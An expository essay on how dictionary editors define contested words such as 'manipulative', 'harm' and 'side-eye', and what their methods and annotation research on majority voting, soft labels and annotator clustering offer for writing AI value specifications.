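# How lexicographers define contested words, and what their methods offer for specifying AI values

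## Word meanings in dictionaries and in AI value specification

Value specification means stating or teaching what an AI system should aim at or avoid, in a form that guides its behaviour. Developers do much of this in ordinary English, by writing specifications (documents of principles or rules for a model's conduct) and training the model to follow them. The rules rely on value words such as "harm", "fair" and "manipulative", which both describe a thing and judge it. Such a rule can guide a model only to the extent that something determines which cases its value word covers.

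The rule "Do not be manipulative" is already in use. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the character it wants its Claude models to have, lists "non-manipulative" among the components of honesty. It defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This definition narrows the word's meaning, but "illegitimate" is also a value word that needs defining. Anthropic partly defines it by naming legitimate means: evidence, demonstrations, well-reasoned arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest so long as they are "accurate and relevant". Deciding whether a given appeal to someone's fear is relevant still takes judgement.

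Researchers who study manipulation by AI models draw the boundary elsewhere. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as the subset of persuasion in which the influencer deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation overlaps with persuasion but differs from it by exploiting vulnerabilities in people's judgement, often covertly. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour over long conversations, uses a broader definition that includes winning trust through "excessive catering" and making a user less wary by seeming to concede a point.

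Suppose a chatbot agrees with everything a user writes about a business plan, and the user comes to trust it and takes its advice on a loan. Under the *CogManip* scheme, this flattery could count as manipulation. Under the definition that contains "deliberately", the answer depends on whether the chatbot acted deliberately, which is hard to determine. A developer who has written only "do not be manipulative" has not specified whether the chatbot may behave this way.

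Developers often settle such cases by paying annotators to label examples and keeping the label that most of them chose. Dictionary editors study how speakers already use the word and record what they find. English lexicographers have worked in roughly this way since Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755, and much of their work concerns words that people use in several ways or disagree about. How much of their method a developer can borrow depends on what kind of statement a dictionary definition is.

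### What a dictionary definition claims

"Love" is one of the most looked-up words on the website of Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, and lookups jump around Valentine's Day. Emily Brewster (2021), a senior editor there, explained why this is awkward for lexicographers in the lecture *The Dictionary, the Definer, and How the Internet Has Changed Them Both*. The visitors can presumably spell the word already and want to know what love is. Some write in to complain, including a man who asked for a new definition because his feelings for his girlfriend went well beyond the printed one. Brewster refers them to the poets and philosophers. Lexicographers call investigating the phenomenon "real defining" and their own work, which concerns the word, "word defining".

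Philosophers draw much the same distinction, between real and nominal definitions. *Definitions* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses gold as an example. A chemist looking for a real definition has to examine the metal, while a lexicographer looking for a nominal one has to examine the meaning and use of the word "gold". The two inquiries are harder to separate for value words. Socrates' question "What is virtue?" can be about how people use the word, or about an ideal that would stand even if everybody used the word badly. "What is manipulation?" has the same two readings. A psychologist who measures whether flattery dulls people's scrutiny is studying manipulation itself. An editor who collects sentences in which people call flattery manipulative is studying the word, and may reach a different conclusion without either of them being wrong.

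A definition of a word is a claim that can be false. *Definition*, a 2020 practical guide by the philosopher David Hitchcock, describes a definition that reports a meaning as a hypothesis about what people have meant by the term. The hypothesis rests on observed uses but goes beyond them, much as calling someone agitated goes beyond a record of their voice and gestures. For example, Merriam-Webster's editors define the disapproving use of *manipulative* as "serving or intended to control or influence others", and add that the influence works "in a deceptive and often unfair or selfish way". The words "serving or intended" imply that speakers apply the term to influence that has the effect of controlling people, whether or not anyone planned it. "Deceptive" is a stronger claim. The recent examples gathered automatically on the same page include a sentence from *Fortune* about parents who left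 the family's homes to their children jointly, apparently to force them to spend time together. The heirs found this manipulative, although a clause in a will is a very open form of influence. A few hundred such examples, though not one alone, would give the editors reason to revise their definition.

Brewster further divides word defining into "lexical" and "stipulative". A lexical definition reflects how speakers in general use a word, and the editor has to read a great many examples to write one. A stipulative definition, in Brewster's sense, records the meaning specialists have fixed for a technical term. For "angina pectoris", the editor follows the medical literature, regardless of what laypeople think it is. "Love" needs both kinds of definition. Most of the entry is lexical, covering affection, sex, benevolence, adoration of God and enthusiasm, but the definition for the tennis score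 of zero is stipulative.

Philosophers use "stipulative" more strictly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, someone who stipulates gives a term a meaning with no commitment to agree with earlier use. Brewster's medical editor, by contrast, is committed to agreeing with doctors' use. A developer who writes "in this document, harm means physical injury" is stipulating in this strict sense, so nobody can refute the definition by pointing to other uses of "harm", only object that it serves its purpose badly. Much of what developers write probably falls between reporting and stipulating. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, where the definer respects some central uses of a word and decides the rest to suit a purpose. Anthropic's definition of manipulation reads most naturally as an explication.

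Hitchcock also recognises advocacy as a kind of defining. Someone who declares that "marriage" simply means the union of a husband and a wife may be both reporting a usage and taking a side. It is easy to do both when defining value words, and a reader of a specification is entitled to ask which of these its writer was doing.

The most common form of dictionary definition is the analytical one, and Brewster explains its parts using an entry for the noun "side-eye". The definition begins "a sidelong glance or gaze especially when expressing scorn" and then lists suspicion, disapproval and veiled curiosity as other attitudes the glance may convey.

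The editor begins with the genus, the narrowest category that includes the thing being defined, which here is "glance or gaze". The editor then adds the differentiae, the features that separate a side-eye from other glances: it is sidelong, and it typically expresses scorn or one of the other attitudes. The word "especially" allows for a side-eye that expresses none of them. Anthropic's definition of manipulation has the same structure, with attempts at influence as the category and illegitimate, agency-bypassing means as the distinguishing feature. Two people watching the same face will mostly agree on whether a glance was sidelong, but they may well disagree on whether a means of influence was illegitimate, and perhaps for the same reasons that they disagreed about "manipulative" in the first place.

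### Describing and prescribing

All the major English dictionaries are descriptive. Their editors record how people use the language, including usages that some people dislike, rather than prescribing which words people ought to use. Merriam-Webster's dictionaries include "irregardless" on this basis. Brewster cites evidence of its use from as early as 1795, and interprets the claim that it isn't a word as meaning that it isn't a respectable one. In a note to the entry, the editors also advise readers to use "regardless" instead, so that disdain for the word doesn't distract from the message.

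Part of the case for describing how words are used is that prescription has gone badly. Brewster quotes the lexicographer Sidney Landau as saying that prescription is "impossible to distinguish from bias". The Washington Examiner's *The Dictionary and Us* (2018) reports that in 1956 an English professor, Austin Dobbins, looked up ten doubtful words in two respected American dictionaries. One dictionary labelled five of them as slang, including "boondoggle" and "corny", and left the other five, including "bonehead" and "slush fund", unmarked. The other dictionary labelled the second five as slang and left the first five unmarked.

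Five years later Merriam published *Webster's Third New International Dictionary*. Its editor, Philip Gove, had cut the usage labels for questionable words to five and applied them sparingly. The entry for "ain't" drew the most criticism. Gove called the word "disapproved by many and more common in less educated speech", but said many "cultivated speakers" used it aloud, especially in "ain't I". Newspapers and magazines denounced the dictionary for giving up on standards, and a critic in the *Atlantic* called its editors saboteurs. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) judged the charges "way overdone", and the details in Humanities' *Ain't That the Truth* (2009) support that judgment. Critics accused Gove of approving "irregardless", for instance, when the entry marked it as nonstandard. Gove held that a dictionary's job is "to record language, not set its style", and added that using the wrong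 word in the wrong circumstances could harm people as much as ever.

Gove's "disapproved by many" matters for value words because it is a description. An editor can report that speakers condemn something without joining them, and an editor who omits the condemnation has described the word badly. *Webster's Third* sometimes omitted it. For example, it included an insulting sense of the noun "jew" without warning that the use might offend, although it included a warning for the corresponding verb.

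Describing how people use a word does not determine how an AI model should behave. Even with a perfect account of how people use "manipulative", Anthropic would still have to decide which of the things they call manipulative Claude should avoid. Some are plainly harmless, such as the manipulative techniques osteopaths use on people's bodies, which Merriam-Webster's editors mention in a sentence illustrating the word's neutral meaning.

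### Polysemy, vagueness and dispute in the word "harm"

The osteopathic sense of "manipulate" is easy to rule out, since nobody would read a rule against manipulative chatbots as covering joint treatment. "Harm" is harder to interpret, for more than one reason.

The word *harm* has several related senses, which linguists call polysemy. Merriam-Webster's entry begins with physical or mental damage, illustrated by a boat in a storm, and then gives the sense in "I meant you no harm". A separate legal definition adds loss of or damage to a person's rights or property. Dictionary.com includes a sense that Merriam-Webster does not, "moral injury; evil; wrong". The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that in the usual legal sense a person suffers harm only when somebody, possibly the person concerned, invades one of their interests, whereas in the ordinary sense an earthquake can do enormous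 harm. A model told to prevent harm would therefore have much more to prevent in the ordinary sense than in the legal one.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), a paper on how large language models resolve open-ended words, treats physical, emotional and reputational harm as distinct meanings of "harmful". Merriam-Webster's editors put physical and mental damage into a single sense. Neither is wrong, and the number of senses in "harm" depends partly on which distinctions the person counting needs to make.

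Vagueness is a different problem, because it remains even after a sense has been chosen. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain it with "tall", which has one clear meaning but no particular height at which it starts to apply, and they point out that "emotional harm" is vague in the same way. If a chatbot tells a novelist that her manuscript is dull, she might lose a night's sleep, feel low for a week, or give up writing for a year. "Mental damage" is the relevant sense in all three cases, but the definition doesn't specify the point at which the damage begins.

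People can also agree on the sense of "harm" and on every fact of the case, yet disagree about whether there was harm. That makes it a contested word, one whose correct application competent speakers dispute, usually because the answer has practical or moral consequences, as it does for "harm". *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) reports over 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposed AI Act, and notes that people consulted on the proposal had asked for a definition. Philosophers have struggled to provide one. The paper quotes one of them, Bradley, who called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it.

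Their own proposal is useful for seeing where a dispute sits. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person affected, and they compare it with a default utility. Roughly, an event harms someone when it causes the utility of the outcome to fall below the default:

$$u(\text{outcome}) < d$$

One case from Beckers and colleagues concerns a hospital that uses an AI system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. Both sides accept that a human would probably have caught it. Score survival as 1 and death as 0. The family compares the death with what a human reader would have achieved, so their default is 1 and they conclude that the patient was harmed. The hospital holds that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy count.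 If the system would have missed this tumour every time, the hospital's default is 0 and it concludes that there was no harm. Beckers and colleagues also treat the dispute over euthanasia as a disagreement about the right default. Their formula does not determine who is right, and they regard the room it leaves for disagreement as a feature. It does show that the two sides disagree about the default, $d$, which depends on what the patient was owed and cannot be settled by collecting example sentences.

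Each of these difficulties needs a different remedy. When a word has several senses, a developer can choose one, or write separate rules for, say, bodily injury and damage to reputation, without anyone having to give up a moral belief. When a word is vague, someone has to draw a line and will have to invent part of it. Hitchcock describes making a vague term precise as reporting combined with stipulating or advocating. Anthropic leaves room for such guidelines, including some on "where to draw lines on medical, legal, or psychological advice".

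Stipulating a definition does not resolve the dispute between the family and the hospital. If the hospital's rulebook stipulates that its policy sets the default, the family will reply, correctly, that this favors the hospital. Either someone with the authority to decide, such as a court, must settle a dispute like this, or the people who disagree must live with it. In that second case, the honest course is to state in the specification that the word is disputed and what the model should do in the meantime.

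It is easy to choose the wrong remedy when judges disagree about how a rule applies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues asked a panel of independently trained models to judge the same scenarios under constitutional rules written by Anthropic. The models often reached different verdicts, and they disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues took this for inconsistency and proposed, among other things, refining the rules until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, and that tighter drafting would only hide the choice between their views. They are probably right about that phrase, but the 85% figure can't establish it, because models and annotators alike produce the same split verdicts whether they have picked different senses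 of a word, drawn its boundaries in different places or taken different moral positions.

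## Labelling by annotator majority

Most training methods need one answer per example, so developers need a way to handle disagreement among annotators. Majority labelling keeps the label that most annotators chose and drops the rest. A 3-2 vote and a 5-0 vote produce the same label, so the label doesn't show whether annotators disagreed or why.

### From guidelines to labels

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, describe the whole procedure for one value word, "sexist". They built a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in the Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan dialects to train and test models that detect sexism in Arabic.

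They began with written guidelines that defined a comment as sexist if it belittled women, discriminated against them, relied on stereotypes about them or excused harming them, whether the target was women in general or one woman attacked for being a woman. The guidelines also described eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, such as criticism of a particular woman that has nothing to do with her gender. Pairs of similar comments, one sexist and one not, showed annotators the difference.

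Bazaid and Zubiaga then recruited annotators through Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for paid online tasks. In a first pilot, they accepted anyone who lived in the right country, but some people's labels differed markedly from everyone else's. After that, they required annotators to have been born in the country, hold its nationality and live there. They settled on two men and one woman per dialect, all aged between 20 and 31. The stricter rule was reasonable, but it also removed some disagreement before anyone voted.

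Each annotator then judged every comment in their dialect, answering yes or no, in sessions of about 60 comments. Two votes out of three decided the label. Bazaid and Zubiaga set aside a fifth of the comments for testing, trained models on the rest, and scored each model partly by how well it reproduced the majority's answers. If two annotators called a comment sexist and the third did not, a model that answered no was marked wrong.

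### Preference data for reward models

Chatbot developers also pool judgements, but less visibly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score responses, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that this process resolves disagreement between the paid annotators only implicitly.

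Nobody counts votes, but the effect is close to a vote. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response $a$ to response $b$ depends on the difference between their scores, $r_a$ and $r_b$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If 60% of annotators prefer $a$, the best-fitting score difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If 90% prefer it, the difference is about 2.2. The scores therefore reflect how lopsided the choice was. But a chatbot trained hard enough to maximise its score will give response $a$ in both cases, including to users who would have sided with the minority.

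### The best case for a vote

Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with clear answers among the rest to check that annotators were paying attention. Individual annotators got between 95.3% and 100% of them right, and the majority got all 450 right. Bazaid and Zubiaga also repeated 96 comments from earlier batches. Individuals gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time on average, while the majority label stayed the same for 95.8% of the comments. Voting removed careless errors and made the labels slightly more stable, but it required three quick judgements per comment. Another team could repeat the whole exercise from the guidelines.

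An old piece of mathematics explains why this works. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now known as the jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters face a question that has one right answer. Each voter has the same probability $p$ of getting it right, and they decide independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

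As voters join, this probability rises towards one if $p$ is greater than one half and falls towards zero if $p$ is less than one half. The annotators in the sexism study averaged 98.3% on the clear comments. At that value of $p$, a majority vote of three should be wrong about once in 1,200 comments, so a perfect score on 450 is unsurprising.

The theorem holds only when all of its conditions are met, though, and annotation work can easily break them. Independence fails when annotators share a source of error, so five people who all defer to the same suggested label provide little more evidence than one. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on data annotation, cites evidence that people who check a machine's suggested label tend to confirm it, and that workers who fear losing their pay try to guess what the client wants.

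The condition that there is one right answer matters more for value words. Bachmann and colleagues connect the usual way of combining labels with "epistemic voting", the branch of voting theory that assumes a right answer exists and looks for the best rule to find it. The 450 check comments met that assumption because Bazaid and Zubiaga chose them for having clear answers. The three annotators split on 34.1% of comments in the final dataset, and the check doesn't show that those comments had a right answer for the majority to find.

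### When annotators mean different things

Suppose that 60% of the people a developer might hire understand a word in sense A and 40% in sense B, and that a text counts as an instance under A but not under B. Everyone applies their own sense perfectly. Condorcet's formula still applies, but with $p = 0.6$ it gives the probability that the majority follows sense A. That probability is 0.68 for five annotators drawn at random and about 0.98 for 101.

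With five annotators per text, nearly a third of such texts would get the label that belongs to sense B, so the labels would be inconsistent. A developer who noticed this might blame noise and hire more annotators. With 101 annotators, the inconsistencies would almost disappear and the labels would be repeatable, but two fifths of the annotators would still mean something else by the word. Replacing the crowd with an expert panel could change which sense gets the majority, but counting the experts' votes would also hide a split among them.

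The loss is easier to see in an example where five raters judge whether two chatbot replies are "manipulative". Raters 1, 2 and 3 take the word to mean influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, which is close to Anthropic's definition. Raters 4 and 5 take it to mean influence that benefits the speaker and harms the listener.

The first reply is to a user who has mentioned giving up her blood pressure tablets. For her own good, the chatbot plays on her guilt by pressing her to imagine her children at her funeral. The second is to a customer who has asked a shop's chatbot about an extended warranty. The chatbot calmly and accurately lists what common repairs cost, but leaves out that the manufacturer's guarantee already covers most of them.

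| What the rater means by "manipulative" | Raters | Reply 1: guilt, for the user's good | Reply 2: selected facts, to make a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that bypasses reasoning | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No |
| Influence that serves the speaker at the listener's cost | 4, 5 | No | Yes |
| Majority label | | Yes (3-2) | No (2-3) |

Raters 1 to 3 alone would have produced the same two majority labels. A model trained on many labels like these would learn to avoid using guilt but to treat a calm, selective sales pitch as fine. If the developer had wanted the chatbot to avoid both, the information needed to train it that way was in the individual votes but not in the majority labels.

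The counts are also ambiguous, because five people who shared the same vague sense of "manipulative" could have split 3-2 over the guilt if some of them thought the pressure was mild.

### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that people who build datasets for natural language processing (NLP) should decide in advance whether they want descriptive or prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, the builder asks annotators for their own opinions and treats the answers as a survey. In prescriptive annotation, the builder writes one belief into the guidelines and asks annotators to apply it whether or not they share it. The terms mean roughly what they do in linguistics, where Gove's dictionary was descriptive and his critics wanted a prescriptive one.

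The choice determines how to read a split vote. In a prescriptive project, a split is a fault, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. A majority vote is a reasonable way to reduce annotators' mistakes, but it doesn't fill gaps in the guidelines. In a descriptive project, the split is part of what the survey set out to collect, and a majority vote discards it. Röttger and colleagues thought the builders of most datasets had not decided between the two approaches, which left the datasets in "an undesirable middle ground". The labels for the two chatbot replies are a fair example.

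Their experiment shows how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

- The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a kappa of 0.20.
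- The second group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its kappa was 0.78.
- The third group answered the second group's question with only a short definition to go on, and its kappa was 0.15.

A short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. Detailed guidelines produced much more, with a kappa of 0.78. That is evidence that people were applying the same rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule was a good one. Röttger and colleagues claim that the prescriptive approach at least puts the rule on paper, where others can object to it. If the guidelines for the chatbot example said that manipulation means bypassing someone's reasoning, and all five raters followed them, the votes would be 5-0 and 0-5. The labels would be the same as before, but raters 4 and 5 would know which rule had overridden their own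 judgment.

Later work has developed both approaches. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) uses the distinction in its advice to dataset builders and classes content moderation as prescriptive. On the descriptive side, researchers now run competitions in predicting disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on the third, whose tasks included predicting the distribution of annotators' answers and predicting each annotator's individual answer.

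Bazaid and Zubiaga combined the two approaches by writing detailed guidelines and keeping every individual answer. Their kappa was 0.53. Kappas from different datasets are hard to compare, and theirs measured agreement on videos about subjects chosen because they provoke argument about gender. Still, detailed guidelines don't guarantee the agreement that Röttger and colleagues obtained.

### Keeping the disagreement

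Developers can keep the split between annotators in several ways, and researchers often report that these methods beat majority labelling. The result depends heavily on what the score measures.

The simplest alternative is to train on **soft labels**, the proportions of annotators who chose each label. The target for the first chatbot reply would be 0.6 for "manipulative" instead of a plain yes, and training would push the model's predicted probability towards 0.6.

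Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator. They first scored the results against the majority label, using macro-F1, a measure that gives the sexist and non-sexist classes equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The averages for models trained within one dialect were almost identical, between 0.751 and 0.755. They then scored the same models against the annotators' actual split. If $s$ is the share of annotators who called a comment sexist and $\hat{s}$ is the share that the model predicted, the error is

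$$\text{MD} = 2\,|s - \hat{s}|$$

On this score, where lower is better, majority labels averaged 0.508, soft labels 0.486 and separate outputs 0.470. The two alternatives matched the annotators somewhat more closely but were no better or worse at predicting the majority label. Most of the individual differences were too small to be sure of.

The soft-label average also masked a difference between contested and unanimous comments. Compared with majority-label training, soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but took them further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight. One would expect this pattern from a model that had become less confident about every comment.

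A score of this kind favours soft labels because a model that can answer only yes or no must have an error of at least two thirds on any comment that split annotators 2-1, even if it picks the majority side. The same caution applies to *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), where the distance from the annotators' distribution was 0.356 for soft labels and 0.575 for majority vote. The measure was Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. This is good evidence that soft labels preserve the spread of opinion, but not that the resulting model makes better decisions.

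*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) offers tentative evidence that soft labels have a more practical benefit. An enthymeme is an argument with a part left unstated, and annotators disagree most about the implicit ones. A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of these, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority labels. But the models also had different training objectives, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the soft labels.

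Soft labels need more annotators than most projects hire. If people divide 60-40 over a comment, three of them chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time, and the comment will look uncontested. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs about each item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. One study they mention recruited 641 people but could ask them about only 15 examples.

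Even perfectly measured proportions would be of limited help with the two chatbot replies. The soft labels would be 0.6 and 0.4, which would make both replies look borderline, although every rater was sure of the answer. The labels also wouldn't show that the same three people voted together both times.

**Models of individual annotators.** A model with one output per annotator can preserve disagreement, but comparing those outputs may be a poor way to find contested texts. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with four annotators who had labelled arguments with the human values behind them, such as achievement or personal security. Methods that modelled each annotator and compared the predicted answers had F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.36 for predicting actual disagreements, while random guessing scored 0.51. Models trained directly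 to predict disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.80.

None of the models in the sexism study could reliably pick out contested comments either. But Bazaid and Zubiaga inferred disagreement from models trained to predict labels or vote shares, and didn't train one to detect disagreement directly, so the two results are compatible. A developer could use such a model to decide which texts to send to more annotators, who would still have to explain what they disagreed about.

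**Clusters of annotators.** In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators who tend to agree. They measure how often each pair of annotators gave the same label to texts both had seen, then use a standard clustering algorithm to sort everyone into a few groups. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, for example, eleven annotators fell into groups of three, three and five. Each group votes on its own label for a text, and a model learns the groups' labels separately.

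Belay and colleagues tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They combined the cluster models' outputs by majority vote and scored the result against the majority labels. For hate speech, the best clustering method averaged 73.9 on macro-F1 (here out of 100), compared with 61.2 for a model trained on majority labels. The method was therefore better at predicting the majority's verdict, but the scores do not measure whether it represented minority views better.

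Some of the improvement probably comes from a weak baseline. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, 55% of the posts are negative, and a model that labelled every post "negative" would score about 23.7. The majority-label model scored 23.5. In the Mozambican Portuguese data, a model that labelled every post "neutral" would score 26.5, and the majority-label model also scored 26.5. These majority-label models seem to have learned almost nothing, which is a problem with the training rather than the vote. The simplest clustering method, a vote among separately trained cluster models, also scored below the majority baseline on four of the 15 datasets where Belay and colleagues compared them.

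Clustering is still the most promising of these methods for a word with two senses. Given enough replies like the two above, it could separate raters 1, 2 and 3 from raters 4 and 5, but it would not show why they differed. In the sexism study, two of the Moroccan annotators called 53% to 54% of the test comments sexist and the third called 35% sexist. The third may have used the word in another sense, or may have used it in the same sense but applied it more strictly. Someone would have to ask the annotators what they meant before sorting their judgements by sense.

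### Whose view the majority represents

Munir and colleagues object to majority labelling on political as well as technical grounds. They reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences and concluded that treating disagreement as noise silences minorities. They write that the vote "typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective".

The support for that sentence is thin. The review groups papers by theme and doesn't combine their measurements, so it contains no estimate of how often any group's view prevails. It cites two papers for this claim, which are not enough to establish what "typically" happens across the field. One introduced "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the demographic make-up of a simulated jury, and Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury changed 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. That substantial effect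 shows that the choice of jurors matters, but not whose view usually prevails. The other paper examined design biases in datasets and models.

The review's own corpus is also skewed, with 72.8% of its papers focusing on the Global North and 10.1% on the Global South. This supports a complaint about where research gets done, but it means the review has much less evidence about majorities outside the Global North. In the Arabic sexism study, the majority was neither Western nor White, but it may well have been male, since the two men in each group could outvote the one woman.

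Munir and colleagues also go too far in claiming that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent annotators or labels. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to two groups and gave one group fuller guidelines. Kappa was 0.78 in that group and 0.15 in the other. Munir and colleagues could fairly reply that the guidelines suppressed the dissent before the vote, but their complaint would then be about who wrote the guidelines rather than about the vote.

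A majority vote favours whichever view is most common among the annotators hired, so one has to look at the hiring to know whose view that is. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the same definition of sexism that their annotators had used. They then examined 89 comments that it had flagged as sexist but that both the annotator majority and their own trained models had labelled not sexist. Of these, 35 were religious or modesty advice, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three annotators had judged 23 of the 35 not sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga counted all 35 as errors by GPT-5.6 Terra, but annotators recruited in another country and using the same definition might have agreed with the model on some of them.

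## How dictionary editors collect and weigh evidence of use

A dictionary's evidence, like a set of labels, depends on whose language it includes. Editors collect sentences that people have already written for their own purposes, rather than recruiting people and asking them questions, and record where and when each sentence appeared.

### Reading and marking

Most Merriam-Webster editors spend an hour or two a day "reading and marking". They go through books, newspapers, magazines and electronic publications looking for new words and new uses of old ones, and mark each find with enough surrounding text to show how the writer used it. The marked passage becomes a citation, which Merriam-Webster says has three parts: the word, the example in context, and the details of the source. Editors began the citation files in the 1880s. In 2021 Brewster said they held about 16 million citations, containing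 about 100 million words, from sources including comic strips, menus and gas station signs.

The Oxford English Dictionary (OED), which traces each word's history through dated quotations, relied on outside readers. They copied quotations onto half-sheets of notepaper, with the author, edition and date, and sent them in for sorting, according to Hertford College, Oxford, whose website hosts a research project on the dictionary. In a remark reprinted in The Pennsylvania Gazette, Noah Porter, who edited Merriam's 1864 dictionary, explained that slips let someone gather all the quotations for a word and put them "before the eye of the definer at once".

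Lexicographers compare quotations side by side because a definition that fits the first few may not fit the next. In *The Definition of a Dictionary*, Fatsis (2015) describes watching Brewster work on the noun "upcycle". She had drafted "an upward trend in business activity" and was pasting dated quotations into a document: airline stocks in 1981, insurance brokers in 1984, mortgage rates in 1997. Fatsis, a journalist, noticed that they all concerned financial products and suggested narrowing the definition to match. Brewster liked the idea, but her final definition was broader: "a cycle or part of a cycle marked by growth, increase, or improvement". The financial quotations fitted both the narrow and broad definitions, but she also used one about Russian figure skating, which fitted only the broad one.

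### Corpora and concordances

An editor who marks passages is looking for what is new or odd, so a citation file probably holds too few examples of ordinary use. A corpus helps because its compilers include whole texts, whatever words they contain. Rundell et al. (2025), looking back over 25 years of a lexicography training workshop, recall that in 2001 corpora were fairly small even for major languages and didn't exist for others. Lexicographers now use corpora of billions of words.

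Dictionary editors search collections of text, called corpora, with a concordance tool, which lists the occurrences of a word with the text on either side. *From Word of the Year to Word of the Week* (Herman, Jakubíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of corpora built to track changes in word use. The software that builds them collects up to 180,000 new articles each weekday, mostly news, in 25 languages, and dates each one. The English corpus contains about 100 billion words. A second tool picks out words that have become more frequent, such as "hyperpop", a kind of pop music, which appeared once in the first quarter of 2018 and 594 times in the first quarter of 2022.

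A word's count can rise because the same spelling is being used for something else. Herman and colleagues found that recent uses of "rag" mostly refer to retrieval-augmented generation, a technique for querying large language models, and that the "piece of cloth" sense has become relatively uncommon. They could not have seen this from the count alone, so they used software that groups a word's occurrences by sense and tracks each group over time. With an unfamiliar word, a person still reads the concordance lines to judge whether it is a plausible new word or a meaningless outlier.

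### The case of "side-eye"

Merriam-Webster requires "sustained meaningful use in a variety of sources" over "an extended period of time" before it enters a word. Brewster says the wording is deliberately vague. The dictionary added "Covid-19" 34 days after it was coined, while "yeet" was still waiting in 2021 because its meaning had been so hard to pin down. The OED's editors are slower. One of them, Jonathan Dent, told Vice that most contemporary words need at least ten years of demonstrable use, though a few get in after five or slightly less. According to the University of Oxford, the editors also want writers to be using the word "unselfconsciously" and expecting readers to understand it, which a writer who stops to explain the word evidently doesn't.

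"Side-eye" met Merriam-Webster's test in 2016, when the files held 29 examples. Brewster read seven of them aloud in her lecture.

| Year | Source | Noun or verb | What the look seems to convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | *Arizona Republican* | Verb | Curiosity about a man rumoured to be rich |
| 1967 | *Seattle Daily Times* | Verb | Checking whether an approach has worked |
| 2009 | *Sunday Mail* | Noun | Hard to tell |
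| 2011 | *Detroit Free Press* | Noun | Possibly suspicion, from a stranger following someone |
| 2016 | *Time* | Noun | Judgement |
| 2016 | *Inverse* | Verb | Wariness of a mosquito that might carry Zika |
| 2016 | *Essence* | Verb | Envy of women who walk easily in pointed shoes |

These examples show where much of the definition came from. It lists scorn, suspicion, disapproval and veiled curiosity, which cover most of the looks in these examples. It doesn't list envy, but the word "especially" allows for it. The *Sunday Mail* sentence, in which people have given a man the side-eye "for a while", is good evidence that the word was in use at the time but almost no evidence of what it meant. Merriam-Webster's editors warn that many citations are like this, and that a large number of them can even make a word harder to define.

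The full set of 29 examples came from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and included both quoted speech and ordinary prose. The examples went back a century, but most were recent. Brewster then checked Nexis, a news database, and found that use grew from the early 2000s, and faster after 2010. Four of the seven examples she read out use the word as a verb, but she defined only the noun and listed the verb beneath it, since a reader can work out the verb's meaning from the noun's.

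### Why spread counts as well as frequency

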